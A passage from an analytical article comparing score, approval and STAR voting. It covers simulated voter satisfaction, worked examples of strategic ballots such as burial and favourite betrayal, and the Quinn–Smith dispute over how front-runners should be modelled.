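These conditions favour a runoff, because the centre of opinion matters in a clustered model and cycles are rare. The result therefore doesn't contradict Smith's. Equal Vote wrongly describes plurality's range of 71 to 86 percent as how often plurality delivers the correct outcome, which VSE doesn't measure.

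In *Simplified VSE graph* (Quinn, 2017), approval voting did much worse when all voters were sincere than when they were strategic. Shentrup suspected an error in the model, but Quinn replied that the result was correct.

The low figure partly reflects the cutoff. Quinn notes in the documentation that the above-average rule turned out not to be ideal for this voter model, despite the name. One likely reason is that a single terrible candidate pulls down a voter's average. Suppose a voter's utilities for six candidates are 90, 72, 65, 60, 55 and 0. The average is 57, so the voter approves four of the six, and the ballot doesn't distinguish the favourite from three lukewarm choices. With the 40 percent cutoff that Wolk and colleagues use, the threshold rises to 70.2 and the voter approves two.

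The stricter cutoff lowers VSE by three points in the random society, but it may well raise VSE in a model where voters often face one or two candidates they can't stand. A single figure for "sincere approval voting" therefore can't show how well the method serves honest voters, because the result also depends on the cutoff.

### The 2023 study

Wolk, Quinn and colleagues refined the model and published the results in an academic journal. Their main comparison of VSE uses 10,000 electorates, each with six candidates and 5,001 voters. STAR voters normalise their utilities to the 0-to-5 scale, following the ballot instructions, and approval voters use the 40 percent cutoff.

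STAR and Smith/Minimax, a ranked method that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, had the highest VSE of the methods tested. Approval-based methods also did notably well when voters behaved in the way that gave the best outcome. According to Equal Vote's page, Quinn joined the board of the Equal Vote Coalition, which Wolk directs, in 2020.

The 2023 study can't show whether the runoff improves on plain score voting, because it covers only plurality, approval, each of these with a top-two runoff, instant-runoff voting, Smith/Minimax and STAR. The direct evidence on that comparison with sincere voters comes from Quinn's 2017 work, which favors STAR, and Smith's, which favors score voting. The 2023 study supports the narrower conclusion that STAR performs about as well as a good Condorcet method in a clustered electorate.

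### More candidates and other electorates

Wolk and colleagues checked the robustness of their results by running 4,000 elections per setting with 101 voters each, after finding minimal differences between electorates of 101 and 5,001. They changed one setting at a time and report broadly similar results, including with 3, 9 and 12 candidates. However, they tried three candidates only with clustered voters, and impartial culture only with six candidates. They therefore did not test three candidates under impartial culture, where STAR does worse than approval voting in the calculation above.

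In the random society, the number of candidates matters a great deal for score voting and very little for approval voting:

| Candidates | Score, fractional | Score, 0–5 | Approval, above-average cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.3% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 86.7% |
| 9 | 98.9% | 97.9% | about 87% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 98.2% | about 87% |

Score voting improves in a large field because nearly every voter finds someone to like a great deal and someone to dislike. The gap between a voter's favourite and least favourite candidates then varies less from voter to voter, so normalising the scores discards less information, and rounding becomes a larger loss than normalising. An approval ballot still separates the candidates into only two groups, however many there are, so approval voting's VSE levels off near 86.6 percent.

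These figures exaggerate the benefit of a crowded field, because each new candidate in the random society is unrelated to the others. In real elections, new candidates often resemble those already running and may leave a voter's best and worst options unchanged. Equal Vote also claims that newer simulations show STAR doing particularly well in larger fields. The random society can't be used to test that claim, because the runoff depends on an agreement between majority support and total utility that the random society lacks.

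### Polarised voters and imperfect voters

Two simulators from 2026 model sincere ballots under less idealized conditions. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional political map and measures how far each winner is from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. A candidate close to that point will usually leave voters well satisfied, though this distance is not the same measure as VSE. The comparison includes approval and score voting but not STAR.

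In three scenarios without sharp polarisation, score voting elected the same winner as a Condorcet method and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The winners' distances from the median were 0.049, 0.042 and 0.096 on a map one unit wide. All three methods did better than plurality.

Approval voting failed in the polarised scenario, where 55 percent of voters gather around one point and 45 percent around another. Like plurality, it elected a candidate from the larger camp instead of one in the middle. Mukherjee ran each scenario 200 times with fresh samples of 2,000 voters, and the ranking of the methods stayed stable.

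The approval rule helps explain the failure. Mukherjee's voters approve every candidate who is no further from them than a fixed multiple of the distance to their favourite. If the multiple is 2, a voter 0.10 from their favourite approves anyone within 0.20, but a voter 0.02 away approves only candidates within 0.04. In the polarised scenario, the larger camp centres exactly on one of the candidates, so the voters closest to that candidate approve almost nobody else. A centrist would have received more approvals from both camps if voters had approved every candidate they rated above average. Approval voting may well struggle in polarised electorates, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from the unusually strict cutoff.

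*A Satisficing Voter Model* allows for voters who are unsure of their own views, as some of Smith's simulations did, and for voters who leave their ballots unfinished. Each voter acts on a blend of true utility, with weight t, and random noise, with weight 1 − t, where t is a knowledge setting from 0 to 1. An energy setting determines what fraction of the candidates a voter considers, starting with those that seem best to the voter. Voters leave the rest blank, which counts as 0 under score voting and STAR. The simulator calculates VSE from the true utilities, so the results include any harm from voters' mistakes.

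Its documentation argues that approval voting has a built-in advantage when voters tire. A voter who would score six candidates 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 but has the energy to score only three would submit 5, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, which no longer separates the bottom three. Under approval voting, the same voter would have approved only the top three anyway, so the ballot doesn't change. A typical voter approves about half the field, so an approval ballot loses little until voters consider fewer than half the candidates, while score and ranked ballots lose detail from the first omission.

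The argument is sound within its limits, but the model makes the task easy for approval voters. They compare each candidate with their average for the whole field, including candidates they lack the energy to consider. The omissions on score ballots are also the least harmful kind. Voters skip only the candidates they like least, who would have received low scores anyway, so losing this detail need not change many winners. The author has also stated a preference for approval voting in a companion essay, *Why I Currently Only Support Approval*.

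In a large electorate, the noise mostly cancels when a method adds up the ballots, because each voter's errors are independent of everyone else's. Errors that many voters share, such as a false belief spread by an advertising campaign, would not cancel, because they would push ballots in the same direction. All three methods would count these errors as real preferences.

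## How a strategic voter fills in each ballot

A strategic voter, unlike a sincere one, starts with the polls, because a single ballot changes the result only when two candidates are nearly tied for first place. The best ballot depends on which two candidates are likely to be in that position and how much the voter prefers one to the other.

### The best score ballot

Suppose a voter's utilities are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so that the sincere score ballot is A5 B3 C0. If the voter instead scores A five points above B, the ballot can overturn a deficit of up to four points. With a gap of one point, it can only make or break a tie. In a large electorate all small margins are about equally likely, so the ballot's chance of deciding a contest between two candidates is proportional to the gap between their scores. The voter's expected gain is therefore a sum over pairs of candidates:

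expected gain = sum over all pairs of (chance that the pair is nearly tied for first) × (utility gap) × (score gap)

These chances assume that some pair of candidates is close enough for one ballot to matter. Without that assumption, every ballot's gain would be multiplied by the same tiny factor, so the best ballot would be the same.

Writing a, b and c for the three scores, the gain is

4 × P(AB) × (a − b) + 6 × P(BC) × (b − c) + 10 × P(AC) × (a − c).

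Collecting the terms that contain b gives b × (6 × P(BC) − 4 × P(AB)). Each extra point for B changes this by the same amount, so the voter should give B all five points if one point helps and none if it hurts. A should get the maximum and C the minimum whatever the polls show, since every point for A helps against both rivals and every point for C hurts.

The voter's score for B depends on the race. In one race, C leads and B is the closest challenger. In the other, B leads, A is the closest challenger and C trails.

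| | C ahead of B | B ahead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Tie chances: AB, BC, AC | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Value of each point for A | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| Value of each point for B | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Value of each point for C | −6.6 | −2.2 |
| Best ballot | A5 B5 C0 | A5 B0 C0 |
| Gain from the best ballot | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Gain from the sincere ballot, A5 B3 C0 | 26.6 | 14.2 |

When C leads, a point for B is worth 6 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = +3.2, so the strategic voter gives B a 5. When B leads, a point for B is worth 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.7 = −1.6, so the voter gives B a 0. The sincere ballot captures 81 percent of the available gain when C leads and 75 percent when B leads.

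Both best ballots use only the ends of the scale, so they are also approval ballots. *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005) proves that this holds generally in large elections, assuming that three-way near-ties are negligible and that a ballot's chance of breaking a tie between two candidates is proportional to the gap between the scores it gives them. *Preference Intensity Representation* extends the idea to other methods that add up ballots, showing that two of them are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots, meaning ballots that no mixture of others can reproduce. Score voting and approval voting have the same extreme ballots, the corners of the cube of possible ballots.

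*range voting harmful* (2024) argues from this that the best strategy is so obvious that many voters will adopt it, leaving those who fill in the ballot truthfully at a severe disadvantage. If everyone is strategic, nobody uses the middle scores, so the paper favours approval voting, or a Borda count that forces voters to spread their scores out. It draws on experience of score voting in polarised committees, and the proof is weakest for small electorates like these.

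### Two rules for drawing the line

Once a score voter uses only 5 and 0, the remaining decision is the approval voter's: where to draw the line. Few people could put a number on the chance of a B–C tie, but many could guess from the polls how likely each candidate is to win. Suppose that the chance of a tie between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning. The value of a point for B then becomes

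(B's chance of winning) × (utility of B − expected utility of the winner),

where the expected utility of the winner is the average of the voter's utilities, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. The rule is to approve everyone the voter likes better than the expected winner.

In the race that C leads, the tie chances correspond to win chances of 1/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 6/9 for C. The expected value of the winner to the voter is 2.4, so the voter approves both A and B, which are worth more than that. In the race that B leads, the win chances are about 30 percent for A, 61 percent for B and 9 percent for C. The expected value is then 6.7, so the voter approves only A, because B is worth slightly less, at 6.

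Weber's advice to approve every above-average candidate is the special case in which all candidates have the same chance of winning. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) derives both the general rule and this special case from the "swing pair", the two candidates that a single vote might separate. It also shows that the average rule holds for a voter who knows nothing about how others will vote, whatever the distribution of their votes, as long as that distribution is symmetric across candidates.

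*Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy* applies the rule to the 2008 Democratic presidential primary. A voter has utilities of 10 for Dodd, 9 for Gravel, 8 for Obama, 6 for Richardson, 5 for Kucinich, 3 for Biden, 1 for Edwards and 0 for Clinton. The voter puts Obama's chance of winning at 45 percent, Clinton's at 43 and Edwards's at 12. The winner's expected utility is 0.45 × 8 + 0.43 × 0 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.72, so the voter approves the five candidates with utilities above that, Dodd through Kucinich.

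The political scientist Jean-François Laslier found a rule that doesn't need numerical utilities at all. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, supposes that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, an error he associates with Florida in 2000. In a large electorate these errors nearly average out, so a tie for first place requires a freak run of them. A tie between the leader and the closest challenger requires the least freakish run. For any other candidate, the least improbable tie for first is also with the leader, because a tie with anyone else would require the leader to fall further still. As the electorate grows, each of these events becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the next, and the voter can deal with them one at a time:

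1. Approve every candidate you prefer to the leader.
2. Approve the leader only if you prefer the leader to the challenger.
3. Approve no one else.

Laslier named the procedure in *The Leader Rule* (2009). The computer scientist Rob LeGrand had devised it independently in 2002, according to *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, an explanatory essay from 2026.

For the voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the leader rule gives the same ballots as before: A and B when C leads, and A alone when B leads. In the 2008 example, the two rules give different ballots. Obama leads and Clinton is the challenger, so under the leader rule the voter approves only Dodd, Gravel and Obama. The voter likes Richardson and Kucinich less than Obama, and the rule assumes that any close race involving them would be against Obama. The expected-winner rule gives a close race against Clinton almost as much weight as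 one against Obama, which seems sensible when the two front-runners are at 45 and 43 percent. The leader rule is more convincing when one candidate has a clear lead.

The rules also differ from the common advice to approve whichever of the top two candidates you prefer, plus anyone you like more than that candidate. This is called "strategy T" in LeGrand's dissertation (LeGrand, 2008, *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*). For example, ignoring the Electoral College, a voter in the 2000 presidential election who preferred Gore to Nader and Nader to Bush would approve only Gore under strategy T. Under the leader rule, the voter would approve only Gore if Gore led, but would also approve Nader if Bush led, because the voter prefers Nader to the expected winner. According to the essay on the leader rule, this hardly mattered in practice because Nader had no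 serious chance.

If everyone follows the leader rule, the polls themselves change. Each trailing candidate gets approvals from all the voters who prefer that candidate to the leader, and the leader gets approvals from those who prefer the leader to the challenger. Laslier proves that if the resulting top two are the same as the expected top two, with no ties, the winner is the Condorcet winner. But the polls may never settle. In an example LeGrand supplied for the 2026 essay, 100 voters choose among four candidates, and B would beat each of the others head to head:

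| Expected leader and challenger | Approvals in the next poll |
|---|---|
| D, then B | A 73, B 56, D 44, C 39 |
| A, then B | C 66, B 52, A 48, D 27 |
| C, then B | D 61, B 51, C 49, A 34 |

The third poll returns to the starting point, so B comes second in every poll. If the voters had begun by expecting B to win, B would have stayed in the lead.

### When the extremes are not best

The argument for extreme scores requires a large electorate. Smith gives an example of a small election, scored from 0 to 5, in which a voter's only good choice is to give candidate B a middle score. The voter has utilities of 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. The voter knows that the other voters' totals for A, B and C are either 5, 6 and 5 or 0, 6 and 7, but not which.

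| Ballot | If totals are 5, 6, 5 | If totals are 0, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A5 B0 C0 | A wins | C wins |
| A5 B5 C0 | B wins | B wins |
| A5 B2 C0 | A wins | B wins |

Giving B two points lifts B above C in one case without lifting B above A in the other. All three candidates are close enough here for a single ballot to change the result, which the formula for large elections rules out. In another of Smith's examples, with only three voters, the best middle score raised the voter's expected utility from about 0.836 to 0.851, so the advantage can be small.

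In a large electorate, a voter's best ballot can score a disliked candidate above a liked one, because the formula gives 5 to any candidate for whom a point has positive value. Suppose there are two liberals, P and Q, and two conservatives, R and S, and the voter's utilities for them are 10, 9, 1 and 0. The two liberals are sure to finish close together, and so are the two conservatives, but nobody knows which pair will be ahead. If the P–Q and R–S ties each have a chance of 0.5, a point for Q is worth −0.5 and a point for R is worth +0.5. The best ballot is therefore P5 Q0 R5 S0, which scores R above Q even though the voter likes Q almost as much as P.

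*Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* proves two limits on how dishonest the best strategy can be. Under score voting, nobody has a reason to give a favourite less than the maximum, because raising one candidate's total can't help anyone else win. With three candidates, nobody needs to score a less-liked candidate above a more-liked one, since the favourite gets the top score and the least liked gets the bottom one. Both limits also apply to approval voting. Such reversals become possible with four candidates, and the page estimates their frequency by having random voters compare each candidate with the average of those more likely to win. About 3 percent of voters reversed a preference with four candidates, 12 percent with six and 30 percent with ten. In simulations with four and five candidates, however, the extra sophistication changed average utility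 by only about one part in a thousand.

These reversals also require unusual information about how others will vote. LeGrand points out that a voter who knows exactly how everyone else will vote can always do as well with a ballot that keeps their true order of preference. Reversals never happen in Laslier's model, because the voter compares all the trailing candidates with the same leader.

### What the runoff changes

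Under STAR, scoring one finalist a single star above the other is enough to cast a full vote in the runoff. For the voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, suppose that the runoff is nearly tied and that the same tie chances now give the probability that each pair are the finalists. Scoring the preferred candidate of a pair higher then gains the voter the utility gap between the two, multiplied by the chance that they are the finalists.

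| Score for B (A5, C0) | C ahead of B | B ahead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 2.2 |

With C ahead, for example, any score from 1 to 4 for B gains 0.1 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.0 in the runoff. A 5 loses the 0.4 from separating A from B, and a 0 loses the 3.6 from separating B from C. The runoff therefore rules out 0 and 5, and the choice among 1 to 4 depends on the scoring round.

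When C is ahead and nearly certain of a place in the runoff, A and B are competing for the other place. B has a better chance than A of beating C, so the voter wants B in the runoff and gives B 4. When B is ahead, the likely runoff is between B and A. The voter would rather see A face C, who is weaker than B, and so gives B 1. In both cases the voter exaggerates B's score but stops one star short of the maximum or minimum.

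By giving B 4 instead of 5, the voter gives up a fifth of the largest possible score gap between B and C but gets a full vote in a runoff between A and B. This is usually worthwhile, but if A had no chance of reaching a runoff against B, the voter would lose nothing by giving B 5 as well. STAR therefore encourages voters to give different scores to the candidates who might win, but gives them much less reason to do so for the others. Wolk and colleagues' simulated STAR voters behave similarly. They exaggerate their scores but avoid giving several viable candidates the same one.

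In *How to vote under STAR*, a discussion among developers of the Python programming language, one voter described filling in a real ballot with six candidates for several seats. The voter planned to use every score from 0 to 5 to have a say in any possible runoff. Scoring the candidates this way separates all 15 pairs, while giving three candidates 5 and the other three 0 separates only nine. The same voter said that under plain score voting they would be as likely as anyone to use only the highest and lowest scores. Shentrup replied that there was no evidence that strategy under STAR was any different, and the voter agreed that evidence was lacking on both sides.

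### Deserting a favourite under STAR

The runoff also creates a danger that score voting doesn't have, because a favourite who reaches the runoff and loses may have kept out someone who would have won it. In an example from Smith's critique of STAR, 15 people have voted on three candidates, F, S and H. A 16th voter, who has yet to vote, likes F best, finds S nearly as good and dreads H.

| Voters | F | S | H |
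|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The totals so far are 43 for H, 40 for F and 36 for S. The sixteenth voter's ballot then has these effects:

| Sixteenth ballot | Totals: F, S, H | Finalists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 S4 H0 | 45, 40, 43 | F and H | H wins 9–7 |
| F0 S5 H0 | 40, 41, 43 | H and S | S wins 9–7 |

Smith gives the runoff between H and F as 9 to 6, which leaves out the sixteenth voter. With that ballot counted, H still wins 9 to 7. To stop H, the voter must score the favourite 0 and the second choice 5. Giving another candidate more support than one's favourite is called favourite betrayal.

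Under score voting, the sincere ballot F5 S4 H0 would have elected F by 45 points to 43. Favourite betrayal, which means giving another candidate more support than one's favourite, is never necessary under score or approval voting. Under STAR it can help when a voter's favourite and second choice are competing for a place in the runoff and only the second choice would beat the other finalist.

Equal Vote Coalition's *Strategic STAR Voting?* says that STAR "never encourages" this, but then describes circumstances in which an honest vote for a favourite could backfire. It argues that voters rarely face this problem because the candidate with the higher score is usually also the stronger one in a runoff. Elsewhere the Coalition accepts that STAR has such edge cases in close races between three or more candidates, but argues that voters would need impossibly accurate information to exploit them.

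That is true of the sixteenth voter, who has to know the totals to within a point or two, but a group of voters could act on less precise information. If ordinary head-to-head polls regularly showed that F would lose to H and S would beat H, F's supporters would know what they could gain by switching to S. They would also have to believe that the race for second place was close. The claim that nobody could ever act on such information is therefore too strong.

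### Burying a rival

Burial means scoring a strong rival below a candidate the voter likes even less. Under STAR, a voter might do this to give their favourite an easier opponent in the runoff. The Equal Vote Coalition argues that this should fail, because a voter who doubts that their favourite can beat a rival must also doubt that the favourite will reach the runoff. Helping a weak candidate could then keep the favourite out of it.

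But a candidate who is sure to reach the runoff can still lose it. Suppose 45 voters score A 5, B 1 and C 0, 30 score A 3, B 5 and C 1, and 25 score A 1, B 2 and C 5. The totals are 340 for A, 245 for B and 155 for C, so A and B advance, and B wins the runoff 55 to 45. If 19 of A's 45 supporters change their ballots to A5 B0 C4, B's total falls to 226 and C's rises to 231, so A faces C instead and wins 75 to 25.

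This strategy works because A's lead on score is secure and C has no chance of winning a runoff. If C were stronger, the same 19 voters could elect the candidate they like least. Under score voting they would gain nothing, since A already wins on the original ballots. Giving points to a least-liked candidate there can only hurt the voter. Approval voters likewise never have a reason to approve the candidate they like least.

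### A race that two candidates keep to themselves

Exaggerating scores helps voters in a two-way contest, but it can also defeat a candidate whom everyone likes. Smith intends the X–Y–Z race, which X won under STAR despite Z's higher total, as an example. X's 51 supporters and Y's 49 see no other serious contender, so they exaggerate the difference between those two and leave Z on 4. This could defeat Z even if all 100 voters liked Z best and would sincerely score Z 5, their preferred major candidate 3 and the other one 0.

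On sincere ballots, Z gets 500 points to X's 153 and Y's 147, and wins the runoff against X by 100 to 0. On the exaggerated ballots, X beats Z in the runoff by 51 to 49, although every voter prefers Z.

The voters have made a small mistake. If two of X's supporters had scored Z above X, Z would have won by 51 to 49. If three had scored them equally, Z would have won by 49 to 48. Smith worries that nobody will notice, because X's victory seems to confirm that only X and Y could have won, and that voters will therefore exaggerate again next time. As evidence that people behave this way, Smith says that about 85 percent of ballots in Australia put one major party alone at the top or bottom. But Australian voters rank their candidates, so they can't put two equal first, as STAR voters can.

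Score voting elects Z on the same ballots, but it isn't immune to the underlying problem. Voters who believed that Z had no chance might carelessly give Z 0, and enough zeros would defeat any candidate. Still, no score or approval voter has a reason to place a major candidate above a better-liked Z, because raising Z to the top leaves the gap between X and Y unchanged. Approval voters who follow the leader rule approve Z if they prefer Z to the leader, as all 100 voters do here. STAR voters can also give 5 to both Z and a major candidate, but they would then have no vote between those two if they met in the runoff.

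Smith also found that a fourth candidate can remove the trap. If W enters the race, and the larger group scores W 4 and the smaller group scores W 3, the totals become 400 for Z, 351 for W, 255 for X and 245 for Y. Z and W then reach the runoff instead of the two major candidates, and Z wins.

### How much strategy pays on average

Examples can show that a strategy sometimes works, but a voter would also want to know how often it backfires. Quinn's early simulations compared the number of times strategy helped with the number of times it hurt. The Equal Vote Coalition reports a ratio of about 1 to 1 for STAR, 3 to 1 for instant-runoff voting and 17 to 1 for plurality. A ratio ignores the size of the gains and losses, so Wolk and colleagues replaced it with Pivotal Voter Strategic Incentive, or PVSI, which they calculate as follows:

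1. They simulate an election and record the winner.
2. They choose a faction and a strategy, such as burial, and change the faction's ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who stands to gain the most.
3. They stop when the winner changes. The voter whose ballot changed the result is the pivotal voter.
4. They subtract that voter's utility for the old winner from the voter's utility for the new one, and divide by the gap between the voter's favourite and average candidates. If the winner never changes, the result is zero.
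5. They average the results over all the simulated elections.

For a voter with utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, the average candidate is worth 5.33, so the gap in step 4 is 4.67. Changing the winner from B to A gains 4 points, or 86 percent of the gap. If the strategy backfires and changes the winner from B to C, the voter loses 6 points, or 129 percent. If each of these happens in one election in ten and the winner doesn't change in the other eight, PVSI is (86 − 129) ÷ 10, or about −4 percent. PVSI would be 100 percent if the strategy always replaced an average candidate with the pivotal voter's favourite.

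For most strategies, the faction consists of voters who prefer the runner-up to the winner. For bullet voting, in which a voter supports only a favourite, it consists of everyone who prefers the first of two randomly chosen candidates to the second. The baseline for each strategy is either sincere voting or "viability-aware" voting, in which everyone responds to a noisy simulated poll, whichever gave voters the better incentive. Under approval voting, viability-aware voters already follow the expected-winner rule.

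| Method | Most rewarding targeted strategy | PVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Favourite betrayal | 14% |
| Approval | Approve only the preferred front-runner and anyone better | 10% |
| Approval with a top-two runoff | Adjusting the approval cutoff | 3% |
| Instant-runoff voting | Favourite betrayal | 3% |
| STAR | Raising scores while keeping the true order | 2% |

The approval strategy that benefits voters is LeGrand's strategy T, which is to approve the preferred of the two front-runners but no one worse. The voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 would therefore not approve B whenever A and B are the front-runners. The 10 percent doesn't mean that approval voters gain by misreporting their order of preference.

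Under approval voting, favourite betrayal scores 9.8 percent, nearly as high as strategy T at 10.1, although approval voters never need to betray their favourite. The gain probably comes from withdrawing approval from a rival front-runner, which voters who abandon their favourite also do. Withholding approval from a favourite who was going to lose anyway does them little harm. Wolk and colleagues left the figure out of their charts because they feared readers would conclude that voters shouldn't approve their favourites. They include it in an appendix because voters used to plurality may still abandon their favourites.

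Under STAR, favourite betrayal, burial and bullet voting all hurt the pivotal voter on average. The runoff table suggests why bullet voting fails. Giving B 0 cuts the voter's gain from 7.0 to 3.4 in the race that C leads, and from 5.0 to 3.8 in the race that B leads. The strategy that helps, which the study calls "honest inflation", gives top candidates 5, compromise candidates 4, an opposing front-runner 1 and the last choice 0. This is close to the ballot derived earlier. Giving every candidate on one's own side 5 and the rest 0 also helps slightly on average, so the runoff weakens the incentive to cast approval-style ballots but doesn't remove it.

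These figures, like the study's VSE results, stayed broadly similar in the robustness checks, including one with perfectly accurate polls. The study left out plain score voting, so its PVSI figures can't be used to compare score voting directly with STAR. Its approval figure is only a rough guide to score voting among people who already give each candidate only the highest or lowest score, and it doesn't measure what a sincere score voter would gain by exaggerating.

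### What PVSI leaves out

A strategy with a negative PVSI can still help in some elections. The simulations apply burial in every election, including those in which a sensible voter would avoid it after seeing the polls. A campaign could gain by using burial only when its own candidate was sure to reach the runoff on score and the candidate who would replace the rival there had no chance of winning, as in the example with the 19 voters. Smith's case of favourite betrayal is compatible with the negative figure for the same reason.

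PVSI also assumes that only one side acts strategically. When A's supporters bury B in the simulation, B's supporters don't change their own ballots in response. Every member of A's faction also follows the strategy, whereas a real campaign would have to persuade them. A change that needs three voters and one that needs three hundred can receive similar PVSI scores, because the number of voters matters only to the extent that each added voter has less to gain than the last.

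PVSI also does not reflect how easily a voter could find the strategy. Approving one's preferred front-runner and everyone better takes one poll and little thought. Honest inflation under STAR is almost as simple, but burial requires judging two different runoffs and the race for second place. Two strategies with the same PVSI could therefore differ greatly in how many people would use them.

Finally, PVSI measures only the pivotal voter's gain. If a strategy changes the winner from B to A, PVSI counts only that voter's extra satisfaction, even if most voters preferred B. When PVSI is high, results for voters as a whole may be better or worse, and measuring them requires VSE.

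## Satisfaction when voters are strategic

A strategy that benefits one voter can leave the electorate better or worse off, depending largely on whether strategic voters have correctly identified the real contenders.

### When strategy helps and when it hurts

In the A–B–C race, 55 voters like B best and 45 like A best, but A and B tie if each voter approves the candidates they rate above their own average. If the scores are utilities, B is the best candidate, with an efficiency of 100 percent, and A has an efficiency of 86 percent, so breaking the tie at random gives 93 percent on average.

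Now suppose a poll shows A and B well ahead of C. Each voter approves the front-runner they prefer and anyone they like more. B wins by 55 to 45, and efficiency rises to 100 percent. The poll in effect picks two finalists for a runoff. Every ballot approves exactly one of them, so the gap between their approval totals equals the margin of a head-to-head vote.

According to Encyclopedia.pub, the Condorcet winner always wins if they are one of two known front-runners and every voter sets their approval cutoff between those two. This holds if voters put the cutoff just below the front-runner they prefer. More than half of voters then approve the Condorcet winner. A third candidate is approved only by voters who prefer that candidate to both front-runners, and they are a minority because the Condorcet winner beats the third candidate head to head.

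The guarantee no longer holds if voters draw a looser line. In the X–Y–Z race, X is the Condorcet winner, but all 100 voters give Z a 4. If X and Y are the front-runners and everyone draws the line halfway between their scores for X and Y, Z gets all 100 approvals and wins. Z also has the highest total utility, so the looser line produces the better result here.

False information about the front-runners can do more damage. Suppose 40 voters score K 5, J 4 and L 0, another 36 score L 5, J 4 and K 0, and the other 24 score J 5, K 3 and L 2. J has the highest total, with 424 points to K's 272 and L's 228, and beats each rival head to head. Sincere approval voters elect J with 100 approvals. Strategic voters who know that J and K lead also elect J, by 60 to 40. But if the press presents the race as K against L, strategic voters in the first two groups approve only their favourites, and those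 in the third approve J and K. K then wins with 64 approvals, and J comes last with 24. Electing K has an efficiency of −31 percent.

This mistake is less of a risk for STAR voters. The first two groups can exaggerate the difference between K and L while still giving J a 4, and J then reaches the runoff and wins.

In Weber's random society, with three candidates and a large electorate, if voters under approval voting approve their preferred front-runner and anyone they like better, about half of them approve each front-runner and about a third approve the third candidate. The third candidate therefore can't win, and the outcome depends on which two candidates are the front-runners.

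| Approval voters | VSE |
|---|---|
| Sincere, approving above-average candidates | 87.5% |
| Strategic, with front-runners from a sincere approval poll | about 84% |
| Strategic, with two front-runners chosen at random | 54% |

Satisfaction is about 30 points lower when voters base their strategy on random front-runners than on accurate ones. In the random society, even strategy based on accurate front-runners lowers satisfaction slightly, because majority support is a weak guide to total utility. Majority support is a good guide in a symmetric spatial model, so the same strategy tends to raise satisfaction there.

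VSE also depends on where voters set the cutoff. If they set it halfway between two randomly chosen front-runners, VSE is about 80 percent instead of 54 percent, because the third candidate still has a chance of winning.

### Who becomes a front-runner?

Smith and Quinn differed over these two assumptions about front-runners in 2017. Shentrup asked why approval voting did so much better with strategic voters in Quinn's new graph. Quinn replied that strategic approval voting was "essentially approval with runoffs". Voters answer a poll sincerely and then set their approval cutoff between the reported front-runners. Quinn added that reformers had thought for 15 years that strategy could only make results worse, partly because Smith's simulations had used completely arbitrary front-runners.

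The effect of that choice is visible in Smith's results. In Shentrup's table of them, plurality's VSE with random utilities falls from 67.6 percent when voters are sincere to 39.07 percent when they are strategic. A majority vote between two of the five candidates, picked at random, would give almost the same result. The better of two random candidates is on average 0.564 standard deviations above a typical one, and the best of five is 1.163 above. Since a majority vote captures 81.65 percent of the available gain between two candidates, VSE should be 0.8165 × 0.564 ÷ 1.163, or 39.6 percent. Most of the harm in that simulation therefore comes from excluding three candidates arbitrarily.

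Quinn's simulation generated media reports by taking each candidate's total from the sincere result and adding random errors with the same spread as the totals. The two reported front-runners were usually the right ones. When they weren't, they were usually among the top three of the six candidates.

Smith answered that arbitrary front-runners might exaggerate the problem but were not wrong, and gave several examples from American politics:

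- Donald Trump became the front-runner in the 2016 Republican primary through fame and by standing out from rivals who resembled one another. Smith cited polls suggesting that John Kasich would have beaten Trump head to head.
- The press treated Jeb Bush as a front-runner in the same race because of his money and family name, and his campaign went nowhere.
- In races for lower offices, the Democrat and the Republican are front-runners from the first day, whoever they are.

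Smith also argued that frontrunner status sustains itself, because strategic voters have no reason to tell pollsters they support anyone outside the top two.

Quinn thought that fame mainly helped a candidate be taken seriously, and that people then either liked Trump better than the alternatives or didn't, so a sincere poll with errors was a reasonable approximation. Smith liked this idea in principle and observed that with enough error, the poll would be the same as choosing front-runners arbitrarily, and Quinn agreed.

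Their remaining disagreement was about modelling. Smith valued a simple rule that was identical for every voting method. Errors have to be added differently to approval ballots, scores and rankings, and a method that produces only a winner has no obvious second-place candidate. Quinn replied that every method tested produced scores or an order of finish, and that the choice among reasonable orders hardly mattered once errors were added. Smith eventually agreed that some finite amount of error must be more realistic than an infinite amount, but doubted that the improvement justified the complications.

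Smith's examples show that fame, money and party can shape the field by repeatedly favouring the same kinds of candidates, an effect Quinn's random errors don't capture. But the self-sustaining trap arises largely because plurality polls ask for only one name. Someone answering an approval or score poll can support both an obscure favourite and a major candidate, so the poll is more likely to reveal a neglected candidate like J. Assuming arbitrary front-runners is therefore harsher on approval and score voting than on plurality.

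### Quinn's results for strategic voters

In Quinn's 2017 simulations, strategic voters in many methods give the maximum to one front-runner and the minimum to the other. Technically Exists reports these figures for STAR on a 0-to-5 ballot:

| Voters | STAR's VSE |
|---|---|
| All sincere | 97.7% |
| Half strategic | 97.3% |
| All strategic | 94.1% |
| Only the runner-up's side strategic | 90.9% |

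Equal Vote gives slightly higher figures for the best and worst cases, over 98 and over 91 percent, probably because it used the results for a different scale.

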